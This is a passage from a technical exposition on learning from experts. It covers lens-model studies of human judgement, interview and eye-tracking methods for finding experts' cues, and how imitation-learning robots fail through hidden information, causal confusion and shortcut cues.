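An equation fitted to a judge's answers can also do worse than the judge. In the working paper, the equation's average advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts, whose judgements contained more that the equation could not reproduce. Kaufmann and Wittmann analysed 35 studies, excluding any that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn. They found that equations did better overall, but found no clear evidence that expertise mattered. In several of the studies they list, the judges did better than the equations. In one, by Grebstein, ten clinicians and five students estimated IQ from summaries of inkblot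 tests, and both groups did better than the equations fitted to their answers, by between 0.14 and 0.19. Each person judged only 30 profiles, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Errors in measuring the judgements or the truth also affect the comparison. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for such errors in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which increased the equations' estimated advantage. But Karelaia and Hogarth warn that an equation should be judged by its accuracy on new cases. Calculating $G\,R_e$ from the cases used to fit the equations can overstate their accuracy, especially with many cues and few cases.

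Fitting an equation to a judge's answers is a simple form of behavioural cloning in which the policy is a weighted sum of cues. Imitation can therefore improve on a teacher who makes random errors, but it loses knowledge if what look like errors are responses to a cue that the copy doesn't have.

### Which feedback helps people learn the weights

In 186 of the tasks, judges could learn through practice, and Karelaia and Hogarth compared the kinds of feedback these judges received. *Outcome feedback* is the right answer after each case. *Cognitive feedback* describes how the judge weights the cues, for example by telling a dermatologist that their ratings depend mostly on colour. *Task information* describes how the cues relate to the truth.

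Task information was the only kind of feedback reliably associated with greater improvement in $G\,R_s$, the combination of matching and consistency. The average gain was 0.35 with task information, 0.25 with cognitive feedback, 0.17 with outcome feedback and 0.28 with no feedback. These raw averages are a poor guide, because the groups started from different levels and only ten tasks had no feedback. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for starting level and features of the task, task information was associated with an extra gain of about 0.1, and they found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped. Even task information had no reliable effect on achievement itself.

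People can learn which cues they have been using without learning which cues they should use. The finding on outcome feedback is less conclusive for expertise that takes years to acquire, because the learning tasks averaged only about 100 trials.

### What a fitted equation can hide

The main difficulty is separating cues that occur together. In the 100 mole photographs, the correlation between an irregular border and a ruler is 0.96. Only the two conflict cases separate these cues, so a single careless rating can change the estimated weights a lot. The standard formula for this loss of precision is $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the cues. Here it equals about 12.8, so researchers would need nearly 13 times as many photographs to estimate the border's weight as precisely as they could if rulers appeared at random.

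The matching index, $G$, does not reveal the problem. If cancer depended only on the border and a judge looked only at the ruler, $G$ would be 0.96, almost perfect, even though the judge was using the wrong cue. A high $G$ shows that the judge's weights work about as well as the right ones in these cases, but it doesn't guarantee that they will at a clinic without rulers.

Many laboratory studies avoid the difficulty by inventing cases in which the cues are independent. Among the tasks in the working paper whose cue correlations Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, 62% of the laboratory tasks had uncorrelated cues, but none of the field tasks did. Brunswik would have objected to the invented cases. He wanted researchers to study judgement with the combinations of cues that people meet in their natural surroundings, because people's habits are adapted to them.

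Regression can also miss cues that matter only in rare cases. It gives each judge the same weights for every case, and a cue that matters in one mole out of 200 barely changes those weights. Judges in the working paper made 88 judgements each on average, and 25 or fewer in a quarter of the tasks, so a study of ordinary length might include no rare cases. A regression on chick sexers' decisions would probably identify the shape of the bead as a cue but miss the rare types that took them years to learn.

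Experts also switch between cues. If hair covers the edge of a mole, a dermatologist can rely on the mole's colour instead. Brunswik called this substitution *vicarious functioning* and considered it fundamental to behaviour. Karelaia and Hogarth concede that fixed weights can't represent it.

An equation can predict every answer a judge gives without describing how the judge thinks. Someone who checks the best cue first, and goes on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter, may give nearly the same answers as someone who weighs all the cues and adds them up. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, discuss the dispute over which method people use, and cite experiments in which most people seemed to weigh and add cues, except under tight constraints such as having to pay for each cue.

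They object that regression ignores how people change as they learn. They propose a model in which a person gathers evidence from the available cues until they have enough to decide, and becomes more sensitive to the useful cues with practice. The model fits both the choices people made and how long they took. Response times are useful because two mental processes that lead to the same answer may take different amounts of time. But a good fit to both choices and times is still indirect evidence about the process.

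### Interviewing for candidate cues

An equation contains only the cues somebody thought to measure. Cognitive task analysis, the family of interview methods used in the studies of surgeons and nurses, can suggest others. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a version that Militello and Hutton published in 1998 for practitioners with no background in psychology.

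The interviewer begins with a *task diagram*, in which the expert divides the job into a few steps and marks the ones that require difficult judgements. A dermatologist might list taking a history, looking over the whole skin, examining particular moles and deciding which to remove, and then mark the last two.

The interviewer then conducts a *knowledge audit* of the difficult steps, asking for real examples of skilled performance, such as a time when the expert noticed something colleagues had missed, or sensed that something was wrong in a case that looked ordinary. For each example, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed and why a beginner would have overlooked it.

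In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a realistic case. At each important point, the interviewer asks what the expert thinks is happening, which cues support that view, what the expert would do next and what mistake a beginner would probably make. Every expert can work through the same case, so the interviewer can compare them.

A more demanding method, the *critical decision method*, starts from an incident the expert remembers. The expert recounts it, and the interviewer helps arrange it on a timeline. The interviewer then returns to each decision to ask what the expert saw, heard and expected then, and finishes with hypothetical questions, such as whether the dermatologist would still have removed the mole if its border had been smooth. Militello used this method to develop training in recognising sepsis for doctors at a children's hospital. The work included an inventory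 of the cues they use to judge blood flow to the hands and feet. Militello reports that the training improved both recognition and patients' outcomes. The cues were evidently worth teaching, though this doesn't prove that the experts relied on all of them.

Interviews are good at finding rare cases and combinations of cues, which regression handles badly. But an expert may sincerely report a theory of how they do the task instead of the cues they use, as the ball-catchers did. Researchers can test a reported cue by adding it to the equations. If the dermatologist mentions growth, the researchers can record it for every mole and fit both equations again. If the dermatologist uses growth, and growth predicts cancer, $R_s$ should rise and $C$ should usually shrink. But if growth always accompanies some other cue, the researchers need an experiment to tell which one the dermatologist uses.

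### Hiding or changing a cue

In an experiment, researchers can separate cues that usually occur together in the clinic. They could edit the mole photographs so that 25 show an irregular border with a ruler, 25 an irregular border without one, 25 a smooth border with a ruler and 25 a smooth border without one. The cues would then be uncorrelated, and half the photographs would be conflict cases. If the ratings are equally noisy, researchers could estimate the weight of the border from these 100 photographs about as precisely as from 1,280 from the original clinic.

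*Occlusion* experiments hide part of what the expert would normally see. Abernethy and Russell (1987), in *Expert-Novice Differences in an Applied Selective Attention Task*, showed badminton players films of an opponent's strokes and asked them to predict where the shuttlecock would land. In one experiment they cut the film off at different moments, and the experts gained more information from the early part of the stroke than the novices did. In another they masked parts of the opponent. Both groups used the movement of the racket, but the experts also used the arm that held it. The changes in accuracy revealed where the players got their information, so nobody had to describe a cue.

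When hiding a cue changes the expert's answer, researchers still have to rule out the effect of the mask itself. A grey patch over the edge of a mole also covers some of its colour, and may make the photograph look strange. A patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture is a useful control. Subtler changes are better, such as smoothing the outline while leaving the colours alone. The mammogram researchers made a change like this by pairing images of breasts from different women, which removed the natural symmetry but left each breast intact.

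An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because experts can substitute one cue for another. Suppose a dermatologist calls a mole suspicious if either its border or its colour is irregular. If a mole has both irregularities, hiding only the border or only the colour won't change the answer. Someone who tested the cues one at a time would conclude that the dermatologist used neither. Only hiding both changes the answer, so researchers have to test combinations of cues, and each added cue doubles the number of combinations.

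### Where experts look

Eye tracking helps narrow down which cues an expert uses. A camera records where the expert looks, in what order and for how long, while they work on an unaltered image. If a dermatologist never looks near a tiny detail, they probably didn't use its fine structure. The order of glances can also show that the dermatologist examined one mole and then went back to compare it with its neighbours, which the final diagnosis would not reveal.

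But people can look at something without using it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists failed to report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

People can also use what they don't look at directly. Peripheral vision picks up broad shapes and movement. The radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second had time for only a glance or two, yet they formed a useful impression of the whole image. Abernethy and Russell also tracked badminton players' eyes and found that experts and novices looked at much the same places, but the experts made better use of the information there.

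Even when an expert's gaze settles on the right place, it doesn't show which property of that place the expert is using. A dermatologist looking at the edge of a mole could be judging its outline, its colour or its contrast with the surrounding skin. To find out which, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others the same.

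## When the teacher sees more than the learner

Knowing which cue an expert uses doesn't help a learner that can't perceive that cue. For example, a model trained on a single close-up of each mole can't tell which moles have grown, even if the dermatologist's labels depend on growth. A short derivation shows what such a model will learn.

### What a copy learns

Call what the learner observes $x$, what only the teacher observes $u$, and the action $a$. The teacher's policy, $\pi_T(a \mid x,u)$, gives the probability of each action when the teacher knows both $x$ and $u$, but the learner's records contain only $x$ and $a$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, behavioural cloning settles on how often the teacher took each action in situations that look the same to the learner:

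$$\pi_L(a \mid x)=\sum_u P(u \mid x)\,\pi_T(a \mid x,u)$$

This is the teacher's policy averaged over everything the teacher might have seen, weighted by how likely each possibility is given $x$. If 30% of the moles that look alike in close-up have grown, and the dermatologist calls exactly those moles suspicious, the model will give each of the look-alike moles a 30% probability of being suspicious. More photographs will make the 30% estimate more precise, but they won't show which moles have grown.

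The 30% figure is a sensible forecast, and a clinic could use it to decide whom to examine in person. But problems arise when the learner has to act. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting loss of performance the *imitation gap*.

Suppose a two-armed robot has to pick up a block its camera can't see. The block is on the left or the right equally often, and the human operator, who can see it, always uses the nearer arm. A robot trained to imitate the operator learns the average of these choices, which gives each arm a probability of 50%. It therefore picks the correct arm half the time, however many demonstrations it has.

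If the block is on the left 70% of the time, the copy reaches left 70% of the time and is correct $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. Always reaching left, the best guess without seeing the block, would be correct 70% of the time. The copy does worse because it reproduces the teacher's variation, which makes sense only for someone who can see the block.

Averaging can do more damage when the action is a number. Suppose a car must steer around an obstacle, and the teacher, who can see which side is clear, steers one metre to the left or one metre to the right equally often. If the learner chooses a single offset $s$ to minimise the average squared error, that error is

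$$\tfrac12(s-1)^2+\tfrac12(s+1)^2=s^2+1$$

which is smallest at $s=0$, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, note the general rule, which is that the average action given what the learner knows always minimises squared error. A policy that assigns probabilities to different offsets would avoid this particular crash by choosing one side or the other. It would still choose the blocked side half the time.

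### Searches the teacher never needs

If the teacher never takes some action for any value of $u$, the average gives that action zero probability. This matters because a learner that lacks information should often go and get it, and a teacher who already has it never demonstrates how.

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, illustrate this with a variant of a classic puzzle. Opening the door that hides gold earns 10 points, and opening the one that hides a tiger loses 100. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The teacher knows where the gold is and opens that door. An agent that copies the teacher without this knowledge opens a door at random and averages −45 points, while an agent that listened first would score 9, ignoring a discount for delay. They also describe a fruit-picking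 robot that learns from people who feel whether a fruit is ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn doubtful fruit around to see the other side, but nobody has shown it that movement.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) tested almost exactly the hidden-block problem on a real robot in November 2026. The block started outside the robot's view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The team fine-tuned the robot-control model π0.5 separately on three kinds of demonstration and ran 30 trials with each resulting policy.

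| How the operator gave the demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Shared the robot's view and made the robot lean over to look first | 100% | 60% |

Giving the operators the robot's view made almost no difference alone, because they still chose an arm using knowledge that the camera hadn't recorded. Once they had to search for the block, it appeared in the recording before they chose an arm. Correct arm choices then rose from 53% to 100%, an improvement of 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27 to 64), which is too large to be chance.

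The improvement in completed tasks, from 12 of 30 trials to 18 of 30, is less certain because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. If every trial with the wrong arm failed, then among trials with the correct arm, the robot completed 12 of 16 without searching and 18 of 30 with searching. In that case, the search demonstrations corrected the choice of arm but didn't make the robot any better at grasping. The experiment also covers only one task and one model.

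### Mistaking one's own actions for the teacher's

In practice, memory can make things worse for a learner, even though it might seem to let the learner work out what the teacher knew as it goes along. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of these choices can predict the teacher's results very well, because if the teacher opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1.

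When the model itself has to choose, it has no information, so it picks a box at random. But if it then applies the same rule to its own choice, it assigns probability one to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is still one half.

With a single choice, this false certainty does no harm, because opening the box reveals the answer. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a version with repeated choices. The learner faces five levers, and the same one is correct throughout the episode. After each pull, the learner receives a positive or negative signal, which is sometimes wrong. The teacher knows the correct lever and usually pulls it.

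Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and that the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The learner happens to pull lever 1 and gets a negative signal. If it treats the pull as the teacher's, the evidence for lever 1 over lever 2 is

$$\underbrace{\frac{0.9}{0.025}}_{\text{the pull}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.3}{0.7}}_{\text{the signal}}\approx 15$$

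The signal is evidence against lever 1, but the learner counts the pull as 36-to-1 evidence for it. The learner's probability that lever 1 is correct rises from 20% to 79%, when it should have fallen to about 10%. The learner will probably pull lever 1 again and count that pull as further evidence.

Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In their simulations, a latched copy kept pulling whichever lever it had pulled first, so it was right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. Tiny changes in the reliability of the teacher or the signal could determine whether a copy latched. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the signal were wrong only 2% of the time, a negative signal would count 49 to 1 against lever 1, enough to outweigh the pull. At 3% it would count only about 32 to 1, and the copy would tend to keep pulling lever 1. A less reliable teacher makes latching less likely, because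 each pull is then weaker evidence.

A choice that the learner makes without knowing the answer contains no information about the answer, so the learner should update only on what happens afterwards. Ortega and colleagues express this in the language of causal inference by treating the learner's own actions as *interventions*.

A learner can acquire this habit by practising in a simulator or with a teacher who reports what they would have done. Swamy and colleagues prove that such training eventually matches the teacher's average performance if the history reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. This guarantee does not cover learners trained only on recordings of the teacher.

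Engineers have repeatedly seen self-driving systems keep repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Information hidden from the learner may explain some of these cases. But a learner can also rely on something that accompanies the teacher's action without causing it. This mistake, called causal confusion, can occur even when the learner sees everything the teacher sees.

### When copying works despite a hidden cue

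Some hidden cues are harmless. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for a single action. It uses a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the outcome by which one would judge the teacher, which the learner's data don't include. Delete every arrow that leaves $X$. The learner can match the teacher's outcomes if and only if some set $Z$ of variables that it observes before acting blocks every remaining path between $X$ and $Y$:

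$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)\ \text{ in the diagram without arrows out of } X$$

If such a set exists, the learner only has to copy how often the teacher takes each action given $Z$. Deleting the arrows removes the action's effects, leaving only the other reasons the action and outcome might be associated. $Z$ passes the test if it accounts for all of those reasons.

Zhang and colleagues apply it to drone footage of motorway traffic, which records the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front. In the harmful case, the tail light affects both what the driver does and whether that action is right. The light therefore connects the action to the outcome, and nothing in the footage blocks that path. In a small numerical version of this case, the driver always scores 1, while a learner that copies the driver averages 0.5.

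Now suppose the driver still responds to the tail light, but the light has no effect on how well the drive turns out, perhaps because it is faulty and flickers at random. A learner that copies the driver using only speeds and positions will then brake at different moments but do just as well.

Copying can also work when the hidden cue matters, if the learner can reconstruct it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has no microphone. The cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras facing all three directions can match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its score falls from 1 to 0.5.

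Kumor and colleagues extend the test to sequences of actions by working backwards from the last one. An early action that the learner can't copy is acceptable if the learner's later actions prevent the mistake from affecting the outcome.

Giving the learner more sensor data can spoil a copy that worked without it. In another version of the motorway example, the data also record whether a car on the left is braking. That car responds to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. A copy that uses the left-hand car's braking therefore responds indirectly to the weather, whereas the human driver's speed does not depend on it. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this, only the copy that ignored the left-hand car reproduced the driver's outcomes almost exactly.

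The test requires knowing the causal diagram. A negative result means only that copying fails in at least one world that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that measured probabilities can sometimes rule out the worlds where it fails, making imitation possible.

### Inferring the goal instead of copying the actions

In the tiger problem, copying the teacher fails whichever visible cues the agent uses. But the teacher's goal is the same for someone who doesn't know where the tiger is, so Vuorio and colleagues infer the goal and plan from that. Their method uses the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, allowing for what the teacher knew in each one. It then adds an assumed penalty for looking for information. Finally, the agent practises in a simulator to find the policy that does best on average given its uncertainty.

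Ignoring what the teacher knows can mislead a learner even about the teacher's goal. In one experiment, the teacher preferred one of two routes, but it was open only 10% of the time. A method that ignored the teacher's knowledge inferred from the frequent use of the other route that the teacher preferred it, and so learned the wrong reward.

The assumption about the penalty for looking can't come from the demonstrations, because the teacher never looks. Suppose listening reveals the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the apparently safe door would lose 6.5 points on average after one sound, but gain about 6.7 after two sounds that agree. Whether to listen a third time depends on the penalty for listening.

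In the experiments, agents that assumed a small penalty for looking listened longer and found the gold more often. At the extreme, when the assumed reward for looking equalled the reward for the gold, they listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger maze, an agent with a suitable assumption did about as well as one with a hand-written reward, and a fairly wide range of assumptions worked. The designers still had to specify where looking was possible, and they gave the method an exact way of inferring the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems would require an approximate one.

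If developers can measure success directly, they can also train the learner with a reward. Weihs and colleagues let the learner switch during training between copying the teacher and learning from a reward by trial and error. In grid worlds and 3D simulators, this worked better than either approach alone.

### Influences that nobody recorded

Sometimes the recorded action isn't entirely the teacher's own. Shao and colleagues give the example of airline pricing. Experts set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data leave out. The final price also moves with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin:

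$$\text{price}_t=\text{expert's decision}_t+\text{cost noise}_t$$

Costs that persist for a while affect both the recent records and the current price. A learner that predicts the price from those records will mistake part of the costs' effect for the expert's judgement.

The proposed solution is to assume that the noise is unrelated to noise from more than $k$ steps earlier. Older records are then unrelated to the current noise, but they still help to predict the current situation. The learner can use the variation in the situation that these records predict to isolate the expert's decisions. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*. The learner also keeps the history, from which it can partly work out the season.

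In simulations of ticket pricing and three walking robots, this method outperformed ordinary cloning, which did little better than acting at random in the ticket task. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, because older records predict the present less well. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, and someone must supply a limit on $k$ that the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit every field, especially healthcare.

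*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the graphical test to tasks lasting a thousand steps or more. It made these manageable by checking only a short window of recent steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The teacher knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The same wind influences the teacher's turns, so the compass readings predict those turns in the training data. The compass is therefore a proxy cue, and the graphical test excludes it.

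Four standard methods that used the compass never reached the goal once the wind pattern changed. In the larger of the two mazes, the best method without the compass succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the teacher. Across all the tasks, including harder ones with a humanoid robot, the two new methods averaged about 90% of the teacher's success rate, but they started with a correct causal diagram that showed which sensor to ignore. Methods with and without the compass had done about equally well under the original wind pattern, so testing under training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

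### What the teacher's equipment adds to a demonstration

A person who operates a robot remotely sees it through a display and moves it through controls, and both influence what the robot learns. If the video lags, for example, the operator overshoots, waits and goes back. The robot records these movements but not the lag that caused them.

The Maniformer team measured how much a policy copies the pauses and detours in its demonstrations. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, with these flaws in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The average wrist path in the demonstrations was 21.5 cm longer in the 80% set than in the 0% set. The robot's own wrist path was 19.4 cm longer when it was trained on the 80% set, so the policy copied about 90% of the extra distance. It also took 29% longer to finish. The team recommends fixing the equipment that causes detours but keeping movements that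 gather information, such as leaning over to look for a block.

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (October 2026), Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues deliberately varied the display. Eighteen novices and four experts used hand tracking to make a simulated five-fingered robot hand put a mug in a box, with 100 trials each. Six novices saw the hand's real shape. Another six saw 11 coloured points at its joints and fingertips instead, so the hand didn't block their view. The remaining six saw the same points, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were coloured and the rest were grey.

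The novices succeeded in 320, 352 and 441 of 600 trials respectively, and the experts, who saw the real shape, succeeded in 360 of 400. Novices with all the points coloured reported much higher mental demand than those with five. But success rates varied widely within each group of six, and the coloured points brightened near the mug, which the real hand didn't do. The better results may therefore reflect the clearer view, the extra signal or differences between the people.

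The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on samples of 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One took as input a point cloud from a depth camera, along with the hand's position and joint angles. The other took the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded within 400 steps (20 seconds).

| What the operators saw | Policy observing the point cloud | Policy observing the keypoints |
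|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points coloured | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The group that collected the most successful demonstrations produced the worst novice data for the point-cloud policy. The same data was the best of the three for the keypoint policy, though by only one percentage point at this time limit. The number of successful demonstrations a group collected was therefore a poor predictor of how useful each one would be.

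Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the operator's display and the policy's observations together. The results support that advice, but they don't show that matching the two always explains the improvement. Demonstrations from novices who had seen the real hand gained 8.7 points from the switch to the keypoint policy, although those novices had never seen a keypoint, while demonstrations from novices who had seen all the points coloured gained nothing. The keypoint policy also had a different architecture and an idealised detector for the mug, so its overall advantage may have little to do with the display.

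The point-cloud policy wasn't missing information about the hand either, since the wrist position and joint angles determine where the hand's keypoints are. The averaging formula therefore predicts no imitation gap from the keypoints with unlimited data. But with only 100 demonstrations, a learner may struggle to use a cue that its observations contain indirectly.

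## When the learner uses a cue the teacher did not intend

A learner can miss the intended concept even when it perceives everything the teacher does, as the mole model does when it relies on the ruler.

### Why training favours the easier cue

Training changes a model's weights to reduce the error between its answers and the teacher's. The error doesn't depend on why an answer was right, so any feature that predicts the teacher's label gains weight. Features that are easier to extract gain weight faster. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a model can learn an irrelevant feature because it is easier to learn, even when the relevant feature is the better predictor.

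A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Let $y$ be $+1$ for "suspicious" and $-1$ for "harmless", and let $b$ be $+1$ for an irregular border and $-1$ for a smooth one. A ruler changes more of the picture than a ragged edge does, so let its signal $r$ be three times as strong, $+3$ with a ruler and $-3$ without. At each step, training changes each weight in proportion to how closely its feature tracks the remaining error:

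$$\hat y = w_b\,b + w_r\,r \qquad \Delta w_b \propto \mathbb{E}[\,b\,(y-\hat y)\,] \qquad \Delta w_r \propto \mathbb{E}[\,r\,(y-\hat y)\,]$$

Both weights start at zero. In the 100 photographs, the border always matches the label, and the ruler has a correlation of 0.96 with the label. The ruler's signal is three times as strong as the border's, so the first step adds 1 unit to the border's weight and 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 units to the ruler's. The model multiplies each weight by its signal, so the ruler affects the answer 2.88 × 3 = 8.64 times as much as the border.

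After that, the ruler accounts for most of the labels, so the model has little error left from which to learn about the border. By the time the average squared error has fallen by 94%, the ruler contributes about 0.84 to a typical answer and the border about 0.13, so the model gets both conflict cases wrong. More training on the same photographs would eventually fix this, because only the border fits all 100 labels, but it would take about 16 times as long. If the two signals were equally strong, the border would contribute slightly more than the ruler from the start.

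Real networks have millions of weights or more, and a large one could memorise the two exceptions instead of learning about the border. The arithmetic still explains why a network can learn to rely on a more conspicuous cue instead of one that predicts better.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, the mistake of relying on something that merely accompanies the teacher's action. A model learns to drive from recordings that show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

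Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty, so the driver is braking in 20 of every 200 pictures. Suppose also that the light in each picture shows whether the brake was on a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only twice in 200 pictures, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops. It is 99% accurate, and the model needs only a small patch of the image to apply it. To predict braking from the road, the model would have to recognise pedestrians, junctions and slowing cars, and guess exactly when the driver would react to them.

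When the model drives, the light is off at first. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the model doesn't brake because the light is off, so the light never comes on. The model made two errors on 200 pictures, and one was on the picture that mattered, where braking began. Testing it on more recordings of the human driver wouldn't expose the fault, because in those recordings the light still comes on when the human brakes. If the developers cover the dashboard, the model has to learn when to brake from the road.

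The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in simpler tasks. They added the teacher's previous action to what the learner observed. In three Atari games, they did this by drawing a small symbol on the screen, while the comparison learners saw the unaltered screen. Across the tasks, learners with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In Pong, the learners with the extra information predicted the teacher's moves on new recordings better than the others but played worse.

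de Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. Two copies of the same network learned from overhead images, and only one also received the car's recent path.

| | Error in predicting the driver (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

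The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the network that was worse at predicting the driver drove better on all three measures. The recent path contains useful information, such as the car's speed. It also shows what the driver has just been doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

The proposed remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one that earns the highest reward. In two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. But the method requires a reward, and people often choose imitation because they don't have one.

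### What robots rely on now

Much current work concerns *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to connect words with pictures, and hope it will look for whatever object the instruction names.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories. They also fine-tuned a model called π0 on two instructions, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they gave it the second instruction but showed it the scene from the first instruction's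 viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

A proxy cue can arise in pooled data even if every laboratory varies its own scenes carefully. Suppose two laboratories each vary the camera viewpoint and the object's position independently, but share no viewpoints or positions. In the combined data, the viewpoint reveals the laboratory, which narrows down the position. Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other):

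$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ is the total variety of viewpoints and positions within the two laboratories, in bits. If each laboratory uses one viewpoint and one position, $C$ is 0 and the link between viewpoint and position is perfect. If each uses four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to a third. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, but the position could be any of the four used there. To remove the link, the laboratories would have to share viewpoints and positions.

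The data are only part of the explanation. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The models varied widely in how often they followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never did, while one built on the language-and-vision model with the best general benchmark scores often did. The researchers examined the inner workings of three models. In all three, the image pushed the early layers towards the wrong task, but the models differed in how well the instruction corrected this in later layers.

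Despite its good result, SmolVLA can still follow proxy cues. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it and five other models by changing either the scene or the instruction. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, SmolVLA and two others still reached for the place where the scene's original target had been. The other three, all from the π family, usually reached for the place where the newly named object had been during training. When the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the target and another object, five of the six models reached almost exclusively for the target's old place. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

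Part of π0.5's network tracked the moved object, even though the model usually failed to reach it. The internal connections from the object's name to the image shifted to the object's new position. The researchers then blocked, in turn, two routes by which an instruction can affect movement. One goes through the image and lets the model locate the named object, and the other goes directly from the words to the movement. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never did so with the image route blocked, but did so 64 times with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route. The model had therefore learned both the intended cue and a proxy cue, which never conflicted in the training scenes. In a larger test, strengthening one route and weakening the other, without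 retraining, raised success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

A single word or background can also trigger a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that had learned to move down in response to the word "red", even when the red object was on top. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment with a real bookshelf in which a robot had to pull a book out horizontally unless another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. When tested against that background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top and made the upper book fall. After the researchers found the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time.

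Some failures that look like causal confusion occur simply because the unintended cue was always correct in the demonstrations. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained robot policies to put an object in a container, using 100 demonstrations per task in uncluttered scenes. The policies succeeded 98.5% and 99.7% of the time on two versions of the task, but only 39.5% and 14.0% once the scene also held similar objects and containers. On a real arm, success fell from 17 and 16 out of 20 to zero in both versions. The robot could still make the movements but often chose the wrong object. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right object only 39% of the time, but when it did, it nearly always completed the remaining steps. Choosing by colour had always worked in the demonstrations, which never showed two objects of that colour together.

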